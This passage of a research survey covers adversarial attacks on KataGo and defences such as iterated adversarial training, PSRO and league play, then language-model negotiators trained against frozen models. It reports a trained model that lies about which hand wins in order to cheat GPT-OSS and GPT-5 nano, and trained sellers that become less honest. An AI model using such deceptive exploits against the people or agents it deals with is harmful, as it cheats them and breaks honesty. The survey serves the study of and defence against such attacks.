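The trick depends on a rule called positional superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Suppose KataGo has a stone at point A, and the neighbouring points B and C are empty. KataGo plays at B, and the adversary captures both stones by playing at C. Playing at A again would let KataGo capture the stone at C, but the rule forbids this because it would return the board to its position before KataGo played at B. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary then gives its group two eyes, the separate internal spaces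 that make a group impossible to capture.

In a game described in *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when the gift was still harmless. Its gift at move 344 revived a group at the top of the board, and another at move 366 revived a group on the left and decided the game.

KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. Even without the rule, KataGo would have gained nothing from the gift. Wu later found that older KataGo networks misjudge the same positions, so the training on rings doesn't seem to have caused the flaw.

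More search helps more against the gift attack than against the cyclic attacks. Pelrine managed the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit, which means no search. His attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo didn't offer the stones, even though he could set up the right shapes.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu was improving a Go program that people use, so he could spare only a small share of its training for defence. Tseng and colleagues put robustness first. They started with the June 2022 network as the victim and the original cyclic adversary, and trained the two in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. When the victim's results stopped improving, they froze it and trained the adversary against it.

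The victims learned quickly and didn't forget. With at least 16 visits, each usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games from all of them. However, the victims rarely won every game, even though these adversaries play terribly by ordinary standards. The adversaries also improved, and each could beat the victims of all earlier rounds.

After the ninth round, the final adversary beat the final victim in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training this adversary took 26% as much compute as training the victim and the adversaries the victim practised against.

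All nine adversaries won by capturing a ring. They differed mostly in the group inside it, which was small and safe in the first round, very large in the second, and a tiny diamond in the ninth. These differences hardly matter to human players, but the victims apparently had to learn each version separately.

The defence made the program somewhat weaker. At 4,096 visits each, the original network won 66% of its games against the final victim, which corresponds to a loss of about 115 Elo points. The victim is still far stronger than any human in ordinary play.

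Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that were not used in the nine rounds. The first started from the same early version as the gift adversary and learned another cyclic attack. They call it the atari adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari, a Go term meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move.

The atari adversary gets the victim to include several bamboo joints in its ring. In a bamboo joint, two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two empty points. If the opponent plays on one point, the player can fill the other and connect the pairs, so the shape is normally very safe. Once the adversary has surrounded the ring, it plays in one of these gaps. The victim connects, as it would in most games, but this fills the last liberty of its ring. It could have saved the ring by capturing one of the adversary's many stones in atari.

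After less than 5% as much training as the victim, this adversary won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits, but only 4% when the victim used 4,096. The second new adversary started from the finished cyclic adversary, and its win rate fell similarly, from 91% at 512 visits to 5% at 4,096. It begins its games by passing several times. *Iterated adversarial training*, the team's page on this experiment, says it isn't clear what the passes achieve.

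After the nine rounds, the victim still had a weakness that search didn't fix. The ninth-round adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, although it too had never trained against more than 512. The two new adversaries failed to find this weakness, so their low win rates at 4,096 visits don't show that the victim was safe whenever it searched enough. Longer training might have helped them, since the original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred V100 days before it suddenly improved. But it might also have made no difference, because the second new adversary had already stopped improving.

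### What attack and defence cost

Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 V100 days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the victim took 8 V100 days and the adversary 1,195. A defender who already has an adversary to train against can therefore block it with very little compute, but finding the next attack takes much more.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, because none of their defences stopped a newly trained adversary. They also report that the defences increased the compute needed for an attack, by an amount that depends on the victim's search and the attacker's starting point. At 256 visits, the atari adversary won more than 60% of games after about 500 V100 days of training, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended network. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary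 reached a 97% win rate after 2,223 V100 days, while the atari adversary reached only 4% after 1,401. But an attacker who already has a good adversary may be able to adapt it with very little compute. The attack on the May 2024 network took 293 V100 days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo by then.

An attacker with enough compute to repeat the victim's whole training will end up with an equally strong player and win about half the games without exploiting any weakness. At that win rate, the most any defence could do is therefore force the attacker to use about as much compute as the victim's training did. (An attacker who has the weights can copy the victim and win half the games without any training.) The cyclic attack on the May 2024 network used 9% as much compute as the victim's training and won more than half its games even at 65,536 visits, so the defence was still far from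 that limit.

Blocking each attack takes so little compute that training against enough different ones might make a program safe. But at the average compute used in the nine rounds, finding another hundred attacks would take about 57,000 V100 days, more than KataGo's entire training up to May 2024, and nobody knows whether a hundred would be enough. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to find attacks with less compute, and for training methods that let a program generalise from a few rings to the rest.

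### KataGo's networks in 2026

KataGo has added transformer networks since these experiments. According to KataGo's training website, the first official release to support transformers came out on 29 July 2026, and the first transformer networks joined the main training run on 25 August. In September, the developers suspected that training problems were still limiting the transformers' performance. By mid-November, the strongest network with a reliable rating was a transformer.

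Nobody seems to have published an adversary trained against these networks, so it is unclear how exploitable they are. The vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained lost to a cyclic attack, which is a reason to doubt that the new design is safe by itself. But that program was much weaker than KataGo's current networks and had never trained on ring positions. The ratings on the website don't measure exploitability, because they come entirely from games between KataGo networks.

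### Training against a population

A developer can search for attacks during the agent's original training. The best-known method of this kind is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which keeps every policy trained so far in a pool and plays them all against one another. It uses the results to compute an equilibrium mixture, which assigns each policy in the pool a probability of being played. It then trains a best response to that mixture, adds it to the pool and repeats.

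Rock-paper-scissors shows why adding best responses to a pool of strategies can work where simple self-play cycles. If the pool contains only rock, the best response is paper. With rock and paper in the pool, the equilibrium is to always play paper, and the best response to that is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, which no opponent can exploit.

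*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a version of PSRO designed with the help of a language model brought exploitability below 0.001 in three-player Kuhn poker, a game even smaller than Leduc. This result used exact best responses. In large games, each best response is instead a trained adversary, and training may not find the strongest one.

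League training is a relative of PSRO that DeepMind developed for StarCraft II. It trains some agents specifically to beat the main agent and others to beat the whole pool. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with other methods in fighting games such as Street Fighter. He froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a PPO exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The agents for the left and right sides of the screen trained separately, so each entry has two figures:

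| Training method | Steps (millions) | Best Elo rating | Exploiter's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the game's own computer players | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Two agents learning against each other | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| The same, with one learning much more slowly | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Against all earlier versions equally | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
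| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

On the left side, the best agent from league training was rated 600 points higher than the best from training two agents against each other, but league training took about 14 times as many steps. The exploiter's win rate fell only from 96% to 94%, a difference within the margin of error. Human players also found they could beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and throwing well-timed low kicks.

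Ding concludes that none of these methods came close to an equilibrium. For PSRO, however, his test was harsher than the theory requires, because he tested only one agent from each pool, and the method's protection comes from the mixture over the whole pool. In the rock-paper-scissors example, no opponent can beat the mixture on average, but an opponent who knew that the owner had released only the scissors player would win every round. To get this protection, an owner has to deploy the whole pool and choose among its members at random.

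League training appears to protect agents better than training against a single fixed opponent in *Learning to Contest* (2026), which studies a group of agents that should share resources fairly while one defector tries to take more. On its measure of exploitability, a fair outcome scores 1 and a group of six with no protection scores 6. Agents trained in a league scored between 1.20 and 1.51 against a defector trained to exploit them, depending on how scarce the resources were. Agents trained against a fixed opponent scored between 1.90 and 2.24.

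However, when resources were scarce, a defector that claimed them every time, whatever the others did, took more from the league agents than the trained defector did. The agents could deter the trained defector by resisting its claims, but the one that always claimed never backed down. Anyone could write such a policy in a line of code, and the league's low scores do not account for it.

A weak attacker can also make a comparison useless. *UC-PSRO* (2026) trained a new attacker for 80 updates against each of two frozen agents that control drone swarms. The attacker's average reward was 0.24 against the agent trained by self-play and −0.39 against the one trained on a scripted opponent. The results varied too much between games for this difference to be good evidence that the self-play agent is more exploitable. The paper suggests that 80 updates may have been too few.

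### Guarantees and their assumptions

Failed attacks cannot prove that an agent is safe, so some researchers have tried to prove it mathematically. *PATROL* (2023) treats the defence as a search for a Nash equilibrium and proves a minimum level of performance against any adversarial policy. This is the minimax guarantee, and it applies to a particular agent only if training brings that agent to the equilibrium or close to it, which nobody can check in a large game.

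In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu and colleagues (2024) train the victim alongside an adversary that learns much faster, so the victim always practises against something close to the best response to its current policy. They prove that the victim approaches the most robust policy available to it, in a number of steps that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Like most proofs of this kind, theirs treats a policy as a table with a separate entry for every situation, whereas changing one weight in a neural network can alter the agent's play everywhere.

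One method in Ding's comparison has one agent learn much more slowly than the other. It is based on a proof that such training reaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games under fairly mild assumptions. With neural networks and about 50 million steps of training, the method produced agents that lost at least 90% of their games to an exploiter. This result doesn't contradict the proof, because the networks fall outside its assumptions. The training may also have been too short.

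### Agents that keep updating

All of these defences produce another frozen agent, which an attacker can practise against for as long as it stays in use. Tseng and colleagues mention that the victim could instead be updated while adversaries are still trying to learn an exploit, but they didn't test this. Their compute figures suggest it could work well against attacks the owner has seen. A round of defence took between 8 and 85 V100 days, so an owner with a hundred such chips could retrain the agent in less than a day, while the attacker would typically need hundreds of V100 days to find a new attack.

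If an attacker trains on a private copy, the owner has nothing to learn from until the first real game, and one game may be all the attacker wants. Other people may also keep using the old version for years. Each update also changes the agent that the owner tested, which is why owners of safety-critical systems freeze them. This worry is reasonable, since the retrained runner did worse against ordinary blockers.

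An agent could instead learn by itself during play. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) trains a rule that an agent uses to revise its strategy after each match of a repeated game, such as matching pennies or the prisoner's dilemma. To make the rule hard to exploit, each round of training includes a new exploiter, a small network that receives the agent's current strategy before every match and outputs its own in response. The rule is also trained against copies of itself, simple learners and fixed strategies.

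The exploiters can train because the agent's rule for responding to each result stays the same, even though its strategy changes from match to match. An exploiter can therefore learn which results push the strategy in a useful direction. Anyone who can restart a copy of such an agent as often as they like is again practising against a frozen opponent.

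## Language-model agents facing an opponent trained against them

Both sides in a negotiation can gain from a deal or lose from a breakdown, whereas in Go an adversary's win is always the victim's loss. An opponent trained against a frozen negotiator may learn to cheat it, but may also learn that dealing fairly with it gets the best result.

Even a strong negotiator can gain from learning how a particular opponent behaves. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that no single policy does best against every opponent in two simple negotiation games. The paper's negotiator adapts without changing its weights. It uses records of earlier negotiations with the opponent to imitate it, tries several replies on the imitation, and sends the one that worked best.

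### Trust-and-Split

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested both possibilities with a game called Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. At the start of a round, each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both ask for a number of coins at the same time. If they ask for $p_1$ and $p_2$ coins, the first player receives

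$$\frac{10\,p_1}{\max(10,\;p_1+p_2)}.$$

Both players therefore get what they ask for if there are enough coins, and otherwise share the coins in proportion to their requests. They then see each other's hands and requests before the next round. On average, each player holds the winning hand half the time, so the rules give these average payoffs per round:

| How they play | First player | Second player |
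|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth, and only the player with the winning hand asks for coins | 50 | 50 |
| The first always asks for all ten coins, the second plays as above | 52.5 | 25 |
| Both always ask for all ten | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| The first always claims the winning hand and asks for all ten, and the second believes it | 55 | 0 |

A player who switches from honesty to successful lying gains only 5 points per round, while the other player loses 50. In a zero-sum game, the other player would lose only as much as the liar gained.

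However, the victim can easily make lying unprofitable. A single successful lie gains at most 10 points. If the victim then asks for all ten coins in the next round regardless of what the liar says, the liar can expect at most 27.5 points from that round instead of 50. The victim can punish a lie this way in every round except the last.

### A small model that learned to cheat larger ones

Piche and colleagues first trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. They trained Qwen only to maximise its own points. It did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit GPT-OSS. Over the rest of the training, Qwen's reward rose and GPT-OSS's fell. These results are averages over three training runs.

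The learner sometimes won coins by misstating the rules of rock-paper-scissors. When it had scissors and GPT-OSS had rock, it would say that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and GPT-OSS should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS went along with this. In the example that Piche and colleagues examined, GPT-OSS reasoned about arithmetic and did not consider that its opponent might be lying.

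A similar run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, started working after about 150 steps and produced the same false claim. The attacker had no access to the model's weights and paid OpenAI about $300 for its replies. Training took about 56 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. Ordinary queries worth $300 would hardly stand out to a model's owner, who might notice a stranger requesting a million games of Go.

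Both victims ran at low reasoning effort, and the GPT-5 nano result comes from a single run. With more reasoning, either model might have avoided the error of treating scissors as beating rock. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may be harder to fool in this way.

The lie seems to be a response to these particular victims. When Piche and colleagues trained models by ordinary self-play, the models became greedy but reported their hands truthfully while still requesting all the coins. Lying helps against a frozen model that gives up coins when given a plausible reason and doesn't retaliate enough afterwards, but it gains nothing against an opponent that will request all the coins regardless.

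### An agent that makes cooperation pay

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen to be harder to exploit, using a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes actions with a positive advantage $A_t$ more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces $A_t$ with

$$A_t + \beta\gamma\, B_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_k,$$

where $B_t$ is the opponent's advantage in the same round, $\gamma$ is a discount factor, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term. The sum measures how well the earlier rounds went for the agent, with more weight on recent ones. If they went well, the sum is positive and training favours actions that also help the opponent. If they went badly, the sum is negative and training favours actions that hurt the opponent.

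The resulting agent plays much like tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. During training, it played about half its games against its earlier versions and the rest against itself. Training requires both players' rewards, but the finished agent uses only the information available to any player.

For comparison, Piche and colleagues trained greedy agents, which maximise their own points, and cooperators, which maximise the two players' total. These are the average points per round in Trust-and-Split:

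| First player | Second player | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

A greedy agent earns 50.6 points against a cooperator but only 30.0 against the Advantage Alignment agent. The Advantage Alignment averages come from eight training runs, two of which failed and produced greedy agents. If those two earned 27.5 points in self-play, the other six averaged about 46.

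In the key test, new opponents were trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents. These opponents had the same kind of training as the learner that had exploited GPT-OSS, but on average over eight runs they gained no edge and learned to cooperate.

Game theory predicts this gain from commitment. The frozen agent reliably rewards cooperation and punishes greed, and an opponent can learn this by practising against it. The agent's owner should welcome the practice, because a greedy opponent that hasn't learned this leaves the agent with only 26.2 points per round.

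Asking a model to play this way did not work as well. Untrained models told to play tit-for-tat did so in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the two moves are easy to tell apart, but they cooperated less reliably in Trust-and-Split and in a similar game without messages.

It is too early to call the trained agent safe to expose to attackers. The attackers it faced were small models that each trained for about 12 hours on one chip, and a stronger attacker might find a lie that the agent doesn't punish. Piche and colleagues offer no worst-case guarantee and note that it isn't obvious how to define one outside zero-sum games. The method also failed on another model, Olmo 3 7B, whose output became garbled in all three runs, although the researchers had not adjusted the training settings for that model.

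The game also favours this defence, because both players see the truth after every round and play again immediately. The agent therefore always knows when to retaliate. By contrast, a company that makes a one-time purchase may never learn the seller's real costs.

### When the other side is still learning

Advantage Alignment comes from research on opponent shaping, which tries to influence what another agent learns. An adversary cannot do this to a frozen victim, which no longer learns. In the test of Advantage Alignment, the frozen agents influenced what their opponent learned.

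In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained language models to shape the play of an opponent that keeps learning. Two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, play simple games in episodes of 20 rounds. One copy, the ordinary learner, updates its weights after every episode. The other, the shaper, updates only after five episodes, using its total reward over those five. It also sees a running count of past outcomes. The shaper can therefore learn to accept a poor result in one episode if that changes how its opponent plays in the next.

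In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other. A shaper instead led its opponent into a pattern of play that the shaper could exploit. Shapers did the same in matching pennies and in Chicken, a game where each player wants the other to back down. In two games where players had more to gain from cooperating, shapers led their opponents to cooperate.

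Letting an agent keep learning may not protect it. In matching pennies, if a player keeps adjusting to recent results, an opponent can draw that player away from the safe policy of showing heads half the time.

### Bargainers trained against a fixed model

Trust-and-Split is an artificial game, but in 2026 several groups trained negotiators against fixed language models in more ordinary bargaining. The largest improvement came from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trained a buyer, Qwen3-30B, against a frozen copy of the same model playing the seller. The buyer received a reward of 1 for paying only the seller's cost, 0 for paying its whole budget or making no deal, and a negative reward for exceeding its budget.

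Training raised the buyer's average reward from 0.01 to 0.77 on products it had not seen. The buyer learned to open with very low offers and then keep the seller talking. In one negotiation over a $70 beauty product, with a buyer's budget of $56, the untrained buyer opened at $50 and soon offered the full $56. The trained buyer opened at $10 and paid $30. Part of the improvement came from learning to stay within the budget, which the untrained buyer had exceeded in about 10% of negotiations.

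The trained buyer seems to have learned to bargain harder more than it learned a trick that works on one seller. When Liu and colleagues tested it against GPT-5.4, a much stronger seller that it had never trained against, its reward fell to 0.41. But the untrained buyer averaged −0.27 against GPT-5.4, so training improved the result by 0.68, nearly as much as the 0.75 gain against the original seller. The attack on KataGo, by contrast, lost most of its effectiveness against other Go programs.

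The seller's rules probably encouraged this kind of learning. Software checked every reply and blocked any sale below cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from the seller's worst possible mistake.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, show what can happen without that protection. They trained buyers and sellers separately against a fixed Qwen3-8B. In each round, both sides make offers simultaneously, and they trade at the midpoint once the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's. On a scale where 0 is the seller's lowest acceptable price and 1 is the buyer's highest, a trained buyer lowered the average price by about 0.45. Trained sellers raised it by 0.35 with one training algorithm and 0.47 with another.

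With the second algorithm, the average price was 1.025, so the fixed buyer typically paid more than the goods were worth to it. The price is never higher than the buyer's own offer, so the buyer must have offered more than its limit, even though it knew that limit. A competent buyer would not do that however hard the seller bargained, so the trained seller had found an error in the buyer's behavior. However, the seller's demands also lowered its deal rate by 28 percentage points.

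The trained agents also became less honest, though honesty wasn't part of their reward. The more aggressive seller's honesty, which another language model rated from 0 to 4, fell by 0.72 points. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found the same price shifts with goods in other price ranges. They didn't test the trained agents against a different model, so their results don't show how much of the gain depends on this victim's weaknesses.

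In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained language-model sellers of four sizes against frozen GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini buyers. They then evaluated the sellers against two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The contracts had 7 to 10 terms, and a seller scored between 0 and 1 for a deal and −0.3 for no deal.

The two largest sellers made modest gains of 0.06 and 0.08 at the standard learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, and similar gains at three times that rate. They opened by naming specific terms in 77% and nearly 100% of negotiations, compared with 2% and 26% before training. Opening with ambitious terms is ordinary negotiating practice. Tabacof and Joglekar could not establish that it caused the gains.

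At the standard rate, the buyers' losses were about 90% as large as the two largest sellers' gains, so most of what those sellers gained came from the buyers. At the higher rate, the buyers lost only about half as much as the sellers gained, and the deals became more valuable overall.

Tabacof and Joglekar's smallest model did play strangely as a seller when trained at ten times the standard rate. Fragments of computer code appeared in 92% of its messages, and more than half of its messages started with "I appreciate". Its overall score improved by 0.05, but it did better by 0.175 against GPT-5.6-Terra, which is from the same family as the buyers it had trained against, than against Claude. For the other versions of this model, the gap was at most 0.079. This could be a sign of an attack specific to one family of models, but with only one buyer from each family, it could also reflect some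 other difference between the two buyers.

Training against a fixed opponent doesn't always find a weakness, even when there is one. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations between copies of another model, then trained them by reinforcement learning against a fixed GPT-4.1. When the smaller Qwen3 model was the buyer, imitation raised its share of the available gains from 22% to 41%, but reinforcement learning lowered it to 20%. The trained models closed more deals, but on worse terms, and GPT-4.1 almost never accepted a deal that left it worse off than no deal.

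But GPT-4.1 could make that mistake. In separate negotiations where no price suited both sides, it sold at a loss 11.5% of the time to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model not trained against it. Bergemann and colleagues blame their reward, which gave nothing for walking away from a bad deal and something for almost any agreement. This is probably only part of the reason, because the buyer trained by Liu and colleagues also received no reward without a deal and still learned to bargain hard. In the GPT-4.1 experiment, up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points came from correct formatting and consistent offers, so the price mattered less.

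None of these groups tested whether a novice could beat their trained agent, a check that was revealing in Go, where a novice beat the program that beat KataGo. The false claim about scissors comes closest to an adversarial policy, since anyone who knows the game would reject it. But the agent that makes the claim also asks for plenty of coins, which is sensible against many opponents. Liu and colleagues' buyer makes low opening offers that work against models it wasn't trained against, so they shouldn't be called an adversarial policy.

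The difference determines which defences can work. Keeping a seller's agent private would give little protection from that buyer, which learned nearly everything it needed from another model, so the owner would need a better negotiator. A buyer that offers more than its own limit has a specific fault. A few lines of ordinary code that block such offers would prevent the loss, however well an opponent had learned to provoke them.
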